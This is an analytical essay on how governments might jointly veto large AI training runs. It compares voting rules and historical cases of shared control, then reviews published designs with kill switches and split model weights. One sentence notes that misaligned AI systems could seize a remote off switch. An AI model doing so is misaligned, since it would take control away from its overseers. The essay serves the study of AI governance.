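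There is some experimental evidence that people vote strategically. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions by majority or unanimous vote, with or without discussion. When the vote had to be unanimous, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory of strategic voting fitted individual votes better than group decisions. Governments have expert staff and far more at stake, so they may behave differently.

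### Bargaining and deadlock

Unanimity also makes agreements take more time and effort. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. That person would consider both the harm they expect from decisions others make against their wishes and the time and effort they expect to spend reaching agreement. As the rule requires more people to agree, the expected harm falls, reaching zero at unanimity, while the time and effort rise, perhaps steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

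Agreement becomes so hard to reach near unanimity because everyone else needs each voter's consent. Any voter can hold out for most of the gains, and the most stubborn get the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock say in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity. They also expect people to insist on something close to it for decisions that could severely harm them, such as changes to their property rights. A government that thinks an AI run could destroy it would presumably do the same.

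Requiring even one fewer signature can change the bargaining a lot. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, compares a small group whose members must all agree with a larger group that needs the same number of votes. The larger group reaches agreement more easily because it can replace anyone who asks for too much. The chapter gives the example of a town where a landowner needs the consent of 80% of the neighbours to use land in a new way, which is much easier to get than the consent of all of them. Likewise, a developer who needs signatures from any three of five governments can turn to another if one is unreasonable, but has no such option if there are only three governments.

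The same chapter suggests reducing the stakes by splitting one big decision into many small ones. Two people who trade a few goods at a time have less left to haggle over after each exchange. Short licences also split up a decision, but they may raise the stakes with each renewal. A training run may be worth little until it is complete, so a veto holder can demand more at the third renewal than at the start, when the developer has spent nothing.

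The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy gets harder to change as more parties have to agree to the change and as their preferences diverge. He calls these parties veto players.

Suppose five veto holders want runs to need permission above 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP respectively, and the current threshold is 10²⁶. Under a unanimity rule they cannot change it, because at least one holder would object to any increase or decrease. Now suppose better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous, so each holder wants a threshold ten times lower than before. The holder that wanted 10²⁷ now wants 10²⁶, the current threshold, and can still block any reduction. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four could lower it to 3 × 10²⁵.

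In this model, adding a sixth holder whose preferred threshold lies between the others' makes no difference under unanimity, because the two most extreme holders already block every change that the new one would. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor predictor of deadlock unless one also knows how far apart the holders' preferred thresholds are. Giving a veto to an ally of an existing holder adds less deadlock than giving one to that holder's rival.

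### Demanding payment for a signature

So far the holders have mostly tried to judge safety correctly. They may also demand something in return for their signatures, such as money, access to the finished model or an unrelated trade deal. Under unanimity, every holder can do this. Under a four-of-five rule, a single holder who asks for too much gets nothing, but two holders acting together have as much power as one does under unanimity.

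Aarne and Petrie discuss several safeguards in an appendix to their report on flexHEGs, which are proposed secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and enforce jointly agreed rules. Their basic design requires every approver to sign new rules, which protects developers from abusive restrictions. A veto over runs needs protection against abusive refusals instead, so not all of the safeguards apply.

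Aarne and Petrie's remedy for hold-outs is to let a majority extend the old rules, but if an extension needs a large fraction of the approvers, a minority can still threaten to let every chip lock down. They note that some people might welcome this, because a minority could use the threat to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. Asking for payment in return for a signature may also be a good use of the veto, for example when a poor country asks for access to medical AI, though the developer would be under the same pressure as if the country had asked for a bribe.

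A supermajority rule reduces what one party can demand in return for its consent. None of the safeguards stops several parties from agreeing on a shared demand, or from presenting it as a safety condition.

### Blocking a rival

A government might refuse every run by a rival country's developers. Under a unanimity rule, that would stop all of them. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four holders must all sign, so 59% of the rival's safe runs fail to get approval. Under a three-of-five rule, only three of those four must sign, and the share falls to 18%.

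The developer's own government may be just as biased in the developer's favour. If one holder always signs and another always refuses, the remaining three decide. A four-of-five rule then requires all three to sign, which blocks 49% of safe runs. A three-of-five rule requires only two of them, which gives a 10% chance of blocking a safe run and the same chance of approving an unsafe one. A regime with only two or three holders might have no neutral holders.

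These numbers are a reason to prefer a supermajority to unanimity, but Aarne and Petrie explain why large states may not accept one. Other states could use their votes to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, either because of a political quarrel or to make that state share its technology. Major states would therefore try to negotiate a veto for themselves. A state might accept a supermajority rule if it didn't know whether it would be the target or in the majority. Buchanan and Tullock assume similar uncertainty about who will be on the losing side, but states that already know they lead in AI are less uncertain.

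An agreement could also forbid rules that favour or harm particular states. Aarne and Petrie would like chips to enforce such limits on future rules, but think the limits would be hard to define precisely enough. For domestic controls on compute, Sastry and colleagues recommend older safeguards, including judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. An international regime could make veto holders publish their reasons and let a panel review them. This would expose the crudest abuses, but a government with competent lawyers could nearly always justify a veto by citing some safety concern about a very large AI model.

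### Two large holders against everyone else

Two powerful holders could agree to sign for each other's runs and refuse everyone else's. In the table, the other three holders are assumed to judge honestly, with the usual 20% error rate.

| Signatures needed | A dangerous run by one of the two passes | A safe run by anyone else fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 10.4% | 100% |
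| 3 of 5 | 49% | 49% |

If two of the five holders work together, a unanimity rule protects the other countries from the pair's reckless runs but also lets the pair stop every run by anyone else. A majority rule makes it harder for the pair to block others, but the pair then needs only one more signature for its own runs. No number of required signatures solves both problems.

Aarne and Petrie raise a similar concern about extending rules when there are only three approvers. A majority is two, so any two could threaten to withhold an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie think a larger and more diverse group would protect better against abuse, though it would be slower. If there were nine holders and six had to sign, two colluders couldn't block anything alone and would need four other signatures for their own runs. But the largest AI powers would have to agree to this,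 and it would dilute their own power.

### Keeping a lead

A leading country can use a veto to stay ahead without targeting any particular rival. If its companies already have the strongest models, it can support strict standards for new runs and lose much less than countries trying to catch up, because its models stay in use while other countries' applications wait.

A ratchet is a rule under which restrictions can only be loosened. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could achieve this by letting owners decline updates, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A regime might start by banning all computations above a moderate size, perhaps after a serious accident, and then add exceptions for those found to be safe. Nobody could later withdraw a newcomer's permission, but a leading country could still refuse to grant it. A ratchet also prevents holders from adding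 restrictions when they discover a new danger, and from making owners install security fixes.

Rules that expire have the opposite effect, forcing everyone to install the latest version, but they create a different way to cheat. If only a few approvers are needed to extend an old version, they could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the looser ones for use in some of their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they run and refuse to return to an older one. They also suggest storing each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures, so that an approver can't secretly sign two conflicting versions. A country could still evade the reporting by moving some chips to a secret data centre and claiming they were lost in transit.

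Even if all of this worked, the leader would keep the advantage it had when the regime began, because a veto can only block new models, not make the leader share its existing ones.

### Control over everyone's computing

The most serious objection is that strict controls on compute could lead to tyranny. To stop every dangerous run, a regime needs to know where the world's advanced chips are and be able to shut them down. Whoever controls the regime could deny computing power to political opponents, or use AI that nobody else may build. If that produced a permanent dictatorship, the controls could do as much harm as the runs they were meant to stop.

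Nuclear controls offer limited reassurance about controls on AI compute, because inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, and checking what they are used for can reveal a lot about their users. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than powerful AI models. They also warn that companies may try to turn government control of compute to their own advantage, that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent, and that criminals or misaligned AI systems could take over a remote off switch.

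Dividing the power among several governments protects people from any one of them, but not when the governments all agree. Five governments that distrust each other may still share an interest in preventing their citizens from using AI to organise protests or expose corruption.

Aarne and Petrie's main protection for individuals is a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. If the current rules expire, the chips fall back on this permanent ruleset, which always allows small computations, so nobody could use the system to suppress small models everywhere. They would also put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices, and have countries write limits on the system into their laws or constitutions.

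The baseline also makes hold-outs less harmful, because a disagreement no longer shuts down every chip completely. It might make states more willing to give up their vetoes, since a state that disliked the new rules could use the baseline instead. But the authors doubt that a major state would accept being indefinitely unable to do frontier AI research, and they expect the baseline to be too hard to build into early versions of the technology. The baseline also protects less as AI improves. If small computations become dangerous and governments can't lower the limit, the regime will fail to stop some of the runs it was set up to stop.

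Aarne and Petrie argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that governments with that belief would impose some oversight anyway. A shared system might be more private and more open than what each would do alone. This is plausible for governments that already monitor chips closely. It is less convincing for governments that would otherwise have left their citizens' computing alone, because the system would give those governments the equipment for control and an international reason to use it.

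## Joint control in nuclear weapons, satellites and the Security Council

The voting models assume that governments will join a veto regime and obey it. Older cases of shared control over atomic energy, military action, missiles, nuclear exports and communications satellites give some evidence on whether they would. The main questions in each case are whether joint control held under pressure, what it delayed, and whether a strong member got what it wanted another way.

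### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report by a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the group assumed inspections alone would not be enough. The group wanted a United Nations authority to own all the raw material for bombs and do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its reactors across many countries, so that no state would end up with most of them if the authority collapsed.

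Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, left mining and refining to private industry. He also added swift punishment to a scheme that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied on openness and cooperation. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity and license the rest. He argued that this would make inspection easier, because anyone else seen running a dangerous plant would clearly be breaking the rules. A veto over compute would lack this advantage, because several companies would still run huge data centres legally, and inspectors who saw one at work would have to find out what it was computing.

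Baruch's list of crimes included running a dangerous project without a licence, which is roughly the offence that a compute veto would create. But the UN Charter allowed punishment only if all five great powers agreed, and he wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted punishment to be swift because he thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants could make a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

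Baruch objected to vetoes over punishment. Such a veto protects a developer that has already done something dangerous, whereas a veto over permission can stop the developer beforehand. A compute agreement could therefore require four of five signatures to start a run, but only a simple majority to penalise an unapproved one. But a great power may refuse to join on those terms, as the Soviet Union did.

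Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a rival plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, leave punishment to each country's own laws and keep the veto. The Spectator (1946) took his statement as a fairly clear sign that Russia would resist any attempt to undermine the veto.

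Each plan also required the other side to take the first big risk. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States almost at once. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little. A compute agreement could have the same flaw if every country had to register its chips at the start, but the leading country didn't have to limit its own training runs until a later stage. The leading country could then study the registers and leave before that stage.

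In December 1946 the Baruch Plan won ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Zaidi and Dafoe say people understood the abstentions as an effective veto. The plan was useless without the Soviet Union, which could therefore stop it by abstaining.

The talks delayed neither country's bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail without the quarrel over the veto. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the US administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's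 *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that the disputed veto mattered much, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

It is more encouraging that the United States made the offer at all. Less than a year after Hiroshima, its official policy was to give up its monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. Secretary of State James Byrnes, once a hawk, had come to support cooperation after finding that the bomb didn't help him bargain with the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think such radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. But people in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities,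 and AI may not cause a comparable disaster before governments have to decide.

### The veto in the Security Council

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. A permanent member doesn't block a resolution by abstaining or staying away. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and could not veto the other members' call for military help to South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned within weeks. With a multisignature lock on AI compute, by contrast, an absent government stops the run.

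A veto is probably necessary to get a great power to join an international body, but it isn't enough to make one stay. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, even though most League decisions needed unanimity, which gave each of them a veto. The United States never joined the League. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has left the UN, and this is often credited to their veto.

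*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. They blocked 265 proposals, fewer than the number of vetoes because two or more members sometimes veto the same one.

| Permanent member | Vetoes on applications for UN membership | Vetoes on peace and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 |
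| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 |

About a third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes kept other countries out of the UN, often because those countries were friendly to the West. The holders of a compute veto might likewise use it to decide who else gets a veto.

A country's use of the veto can change a great deal over time. The Soviet Union cast 79 vetoes in the UN's first ten years, according to TRT World's *History of veto power*, while Britain cast its first in 1956, during the Suez crisis, and has not cast one since 1989. Security Council Report's *In Hindsights* (2026) finds that vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and that divisions among the permanent members have held up serious work on Myanmar, Sudan, the Middle East and Ukraine. These counts are only a rough measure of what the veto stops, because governments often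 drop drafts they expect to fail and sometimes force a vote to make a rival veto in public.

The vetoes most relevant to compute are those against monitoring. In March 2024 Russia ended an expert panel's fourteen years of monitoring sanctions on North Korea by vetoing the panel's renewal. Something similar has now happened with Iran, even though the 2015 nuclear deal was designed to get round the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the suspended UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could only help to bring them back.

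Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. Russia and China called the move invalid and said the sanctions had ended for good that October. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension of the expert panel on Iran, although eleven of the fifteen members voted for it. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel. The committee in charge of the sanctions had no chair and could not work. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every country.

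The sanctions on North Korea stay in force until the Security Council agrees to remove them, but the monitors needed the Council to renew their mandate every year. In a compute regime built this way, a single veto could end inspections while the compute threshold stayed in force. Its founders could instead give the inspectors a permanent mandate and budget, and let someone other than the veto holders appoint them.

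The Council veto reliably stops collective action, but it does not stop permanent members from acting alone or with allies. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 after failing to get a new resolution. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and then vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion. A compute veto is harder to make work, because it must stop a powerful member's own project.

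### Two keys for the Thor missiles

In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with sixty Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. British crews operated the missiles, and the nuclear warheads stayed in American custody. The two governments agreed that any launch would be a joint decision, so a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

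This arrangement comes closer to a start switch for compute than any UN vote does, because neither government had to trust the other to obey a refusal. It lasted until Britain retired the missiles in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews had nearly all the missiles ready to fire, and the two-key rule stayed in place. But neither government asked for a launch, so nobody learned whether one would have refused or how the other would have reacted.

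The second key probably added little delay when both governments agreed, since the crews already needed about 15 minutes to prepare a missile. It also gave neither country much power over the other, because either could still have started a nuclear war if the other had refused to turn its key. Britain had its own bombers and atomic bombs, and the United States had a far larger force outside Britain. A shared lock on AI chips would likewise do little to restrain a government that owned enough chips without the lock.

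### Consensus among nuclear exporters

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for what its members may sell and on what conditions. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government licenses its own exports.

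By the 1990s the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines ruled out most nuclear sales to countries like India, which had the bomb but would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. The United States later wanted an exception for India, which all 45 members had to accept. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, and a meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. The group granted the waiver two weeks later, after heavy American lobbying and a public statement in which India reassured the holdouts by reaffirming its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

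In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, again with American support. China led the opposition, on the grounds that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India was still outside the group in 2025. Its exclusion was less harmful than it might seem, because the waiver already allowed it to buy reactors and fuel. Every member has the same formal right to refuse, but China could withstand American pressure much more easily than Ireland could. Many members of a compute regime may likewise hold a veto, but perhaps only two or three would dare to use it against a great power.

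Strong members have got around the group's rules while still being able to say they were following them. Russia sold fuel for an Indian power station in 2001 under an exception for safety emergencies, although nearly all the other members thought the exception did not apply. China kept building reactors in Pakistan by arguing that an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The holders of a compute veto would need a way to settle such arguments, or governments could use any exemption for safety research or existing projects to get around the veto.

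### Weighted votes in Intelsat

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members unequal votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a promising model for a joint AI project, so its account is partly advocacy. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international and long-distance domestic telephone traffic. Counting domestic traffic helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support.

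The allies' power to refuse was weaker. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. But for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within sixty days, so Europe could delay them but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

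Veto holders could use a similar rule for training runs. If two of five governments refused, a run might stop for sixty days, after which three signatures would be enough for it to proceed. This would leave time for more tests and limit what a hold-out could demand, but it would protect poorly against a danger that nobody could demonstrate in that time.

Intelsat is also the best evidence that governments can set up joint control quickly. The United States committed itself by law to an international system in August 1962 and signed interim agreements with its partners in August 1964. The first satellite was launched in April 1965. Forethought attributes the speed partly to the American desire for a quick victory in the space race. The talks also involved few parties, since the European countries negotiated as a bloc, and the negotiators left the hardest questions for later.

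But the United States had also kept the talks out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would drag them out. So a dominant country took two years to reach a deal with its own allies, on terms that favoured it. A compute agreement without China might be just as quick, but it would do little about the race with China. The permanent agreement, which gave the others more power, took twice as long, from the start of talks in February 1969 until it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the company the US government had created to run the system.

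Later, members increasingly acted outside Intelsat. The interim agreements had not allowed separate regional systems, but the permanent one included a procedure for setting them up. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. Armed forces had also built their own satellites. This was not disastrous, because rival satellites mostly made calls cheaper, but a rival training project outside a compute veto could defeat the agreement's purpose. Forethought's 2026 design, which borrows Intelsat's weighted votes, would guard against this with a ban on outside frontier training.

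### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

Many people who want an international agency for AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, as does Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Both uranium and chips go through a long and expensive process that governments can monitor. Inspectors follow uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant, and they could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips are easier to monitor in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59.

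The comparison weakens once the buyer has the goods. Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The state would have to enrich ordinary reactor fuel further, and inspectors may notice. AI chips need no such processing, so the owner of the 200,000 chips in the earlier example could use them to answer customers' questions one day and start a secret training run the next. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the run would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than twelve days. With only a tenth of the chips, it would take about four months, while the rest continued to serve customers.

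A forbidden computation also leaves little for inspectors to find. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders. They add that many nuclear inspections rely on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can wipe surfaces and find particles from enrichment long after the work has ended. A training run uses a lot of electricity, but so does a permitted job on the same chips, and the chips look the same after either one.

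A trained AI model is also easier to steal than a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues cite research which found that information about bomb design is often not enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs the material and practical skill. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can skip the training. Veto holders could therefore refuse many dangerous training runs and still lose control if someone stole the weights from a project they had approved.

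Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring a country little further advantage once it has enough to strike back after any attack, so it can accept a limit at that point, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government that expects an advantage from every new model would therefore give up more by accepting a refusal. They also note that private companies do most AI development, whereas states controlled the early nuclear programmes, so governments in a compute regime would be making promises about projects they do not run.

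Effective control came slowly even for uranium. Sastry and colleagues give the nuclear regime some credit for the low number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism, but acknowledge that the regime grew over decades, mostly in response to crises. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, was formed because India's nuclear test showed that the earlier rules had failed.

### The agreements that never happened

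Four of these five attempts led to a working arrangement, which makes joint control look easier than it is. Proposals that go nowhere are easily forgotten because they don't leave behind the treaties, officials and archives that lasting arrangements do. The Baruch Plan failed but is still remembered because the bomb mattered so much. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise seven proposals for the control of atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, none of which took effect. They mention the little-known efforts to put aviation under international control before 1945 as perhaps the next best parallel. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often joint control succeeds.

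The available evidence may understate how well the consensus rule works. If a government drops a nuclear sale because it expects other exporters to object, the rule has worked, but there may be no public record of it.

The four arrangements that did start also required less of their strongest members than a compute veto would. Britain and the United States were close allies when they shared the Thor missiles, and Intelsat began among American allies. The nuclear exporters mainly restricted what other countries could buy. The Security Council includes rivals, but its permanent members can veto any measure against themselves. Only the Baruch Plan would have required two rival powers to give up independent control of the technology they cared about most.

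## Published designs for an international approval regime

Six designs published between 2023 and 2026 describe how governments might jointly control the largest AI projects. Only one clearly lets each of two rival governments refuse an individual training run, and it bans all larger runs. The others rely more on a monopoly, a limit on the pace of development, a threat to cut off chips, or a switch that stops work under way.

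Every design has to settle the five choices described earlier, including which uses need permission and whether permission can end during a run. Three of the designs would have countries develop AI together and build checks into the shared project. The other three would mainly leave development to separate companies and countries and limit what they may do.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one international facility do all advanced AI development. Member states would make cloud companies block any other training run above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue. The facility would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits.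 It would move on to stronger models only after proving the current ones safe.

Under this design, work stops if no decision is made. But the paper sets out no voting rule, so it is unclear who would judge whether a model was safe enough. A country that joined would give up its own advanced AI without knowing whether it could stop a run at the shared facility. Hausenloy and colleagues want nearly every country in the moratorium but only a carefully chosen group in the most sensitive research, so most members would have to rely on what that group told them. They say they do not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

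### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill's 2026 design for Forethought, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", has voting rules detailed enough to check. He presents the design as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The proposed project has nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because chip production depends on their companies. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is not a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. China could join later as an ordinary member, on the assumption that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

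Members pay for the project by buying equity, and a country's votes are proportional to its equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the rules on large training runs and do not attack members. Ordinary members and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies get no votes.

A simple majority settles most questions. The United States can pass or block any of these alone, because everyone else together never has more than 48% of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States alone, or any four founders together, can block one.

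How much the two-thirds vote restrains the United States depends on who buys the 23%. If companies buy all of it, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. This assumes that equity owned by companies isn't counted and that the countries in good standing can vote with their 10%.

| Part of the 23% that countries buy | Votes in use | US share | Votes the US needs from others for two-thirds |
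|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| 5 points | 82 | 63.4% | 2.7 |
| 10 points | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
| All 23 points | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States falls below two-thirds of the votes once other countries buy more than one percentage point of the equity, since 52 of 78 is exactly two-thirds. An American government that wanted to decide alone would therefore have a reason to sell the equity to companies rather than countries, whatever the other founders preferred. If the countries in good standing received profits but no votes, the United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries bought more than 11 points.

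The main description of the design also requires six founders to agree to major decisions, which gives any four a veto. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, if companies held the 23%, the United States could pass every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. A negotiator for one of the smaller founders would first want the veto added to the treaty.

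Countries outside the founding group cannot block anything that all nine founders want. Even if they bought all 23%, they would hold only 33% of the votes, and blocking takes more than 33.3%. If China bought the whole 23%, it would still need the support of countries with more than 10% of the votes to block a major decision. The design could let allies of the United States restrain it, but it would give China, the main US rival, little control in return for its investment.

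### Why starting a run is not a major decision

The major decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on the goals it is given, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which countries may join, how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend it. They do not include starting a training run or granting the permission members need for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. Both therefore seem to fall under the simple-majority rule, which leaves them to the United States.

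The threshold is also high enough that the run in the first section's example, at exactly 10²⁷ FLOP, would not have needed permission. The project can change the threshold as algorithms improve, and this isn't a major decision either.

Adding large training runs to the list would make a big difference. The table compares the apparent rule with two stricter ones, again assuming that each government misjudges a run 20% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that companies hold the 23%.

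| Who must agree to a run | Dangerous runs that pass | Safe runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 20% | 20% |
| The United States and any five other founders | 0.2% | 25% |
| Any six of the nine founders | 0.3% | 8.6% |

Giving the founders a vote on each run would stop nearly all dangerous runs. Keeping an American veto as well would add very little safety and nearly triple the number of safe runs refused. The real benefit would be smaller than in the table, because governments that share intelligence are likely to make the same mistakes. The American veto is also there for political reasons. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it would otherwise probably dominate AI without partners, and because a project that did not serve American interests would probably never begin.

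The allies would have some indirect influence over training. The draft treaty requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions a developer must take as its models become more capable. Adopting the policy takes two-thirds of the votes, and members could use it to specify test results that would force a training run to stop. But if the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could write the policy alone.

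Otherwise, the founders' strongest voting right applies to deployment, after the model has been trained. By then someone can steal it. The project's own staff may also be using it to do AI research, and the treaty would have to specify whether that counts as deployment. An AI that speeds up AI research could change the balance of power inside the project before any customer sees it.

### Kill switches and divided weights

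Two physical checks could give the other founders more power than their votes do. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founding leaders would also have kill switches, meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has created AGI.

The proposal does not settle how many leaders must act together to use a switch. If one is enough, any founder can veto any run on its own, so New Zealand could halt an American run that it had no power to refuse in a vote. At the same error rate, a safe run would survive nine independent judgements only 13% of the time, though leaders would probably save the switch for emergencies and so stop fewer safe runs in practice. If all nine must act together, the switch cannot be used against the United States without its agreement. Letting any four founders operate the switches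 would match the rule for major decisions and avoid both problems.

The second check, if technically feasible, divides an encrypted copy of the model weights among the nine founders, six of whom must agree to decrypt it. Unlike a major decision, this doesn't require the United States' consent, so six allies could unlock the model over its objection. They would also have data centres at home to run it on, but they could legally deploy it only with two-thirds of the votes.

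Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre normally needs usable weights to train or run a model. A government that seized a data centre while it was doing either might get those weights. The kill switches and the divided weights therefore depend on each other, and the switches have to stop the machines before anyone can copy the weights.

Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each country will demand protection against the others and the median democratic leader is much less likely to want authoritarian rule than one picked at random. The point about the median applies only to decisions that several leaders must agree on. The American president makes ordinary decisions alone, and the coalition's safety then depends on that one person. The list of major decisions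 and the rules for the kill switches therefore matter more than the number of members.

The design would also speed up AI development, at least at first. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project far enough ahead that it could slow down at crucial moments. MacAskill would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over when to stop and start. That trade is good only if the project does stop, and on the votes alone the United States would again have the main say in that decision. The treaty is also interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. A country that already controlled the technology might then have little reason to offer better terms.

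### A minority that can stop the work

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy focuses more on stopping projects than on deciding whether they may start. It proposes an International Organisation Controlling Compute Resources, which would move most of the compute used for frontier AI into a few secure sites, beginning with existing large data centres. The organisation's structure is based on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority in 1952. A strong executive would run the organisation, but member governments could check it on important decisions and a parliament could dismiss it.

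AI research above a compute threshold could take place only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. States would get access to the resulting models for approved purposes, under monitoring, and would gradually regain control over more of the compute. A quota system could eventually divide the compute according to population and need, so that the country that led at the start would not keep its advantage forever.

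Member states acting together could shut down compute even if the organisation wanted to continue. The proposal suggests that about 30% of members should be enough, but allows for a higher figure, possibly more than half. The threshold is meant to keep a majority from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to intervene, and to keep one country or a small handful from abusing the shutdown power. As a last resort, states with the means could attack the data centres, which would be built in remote areas for that reason.

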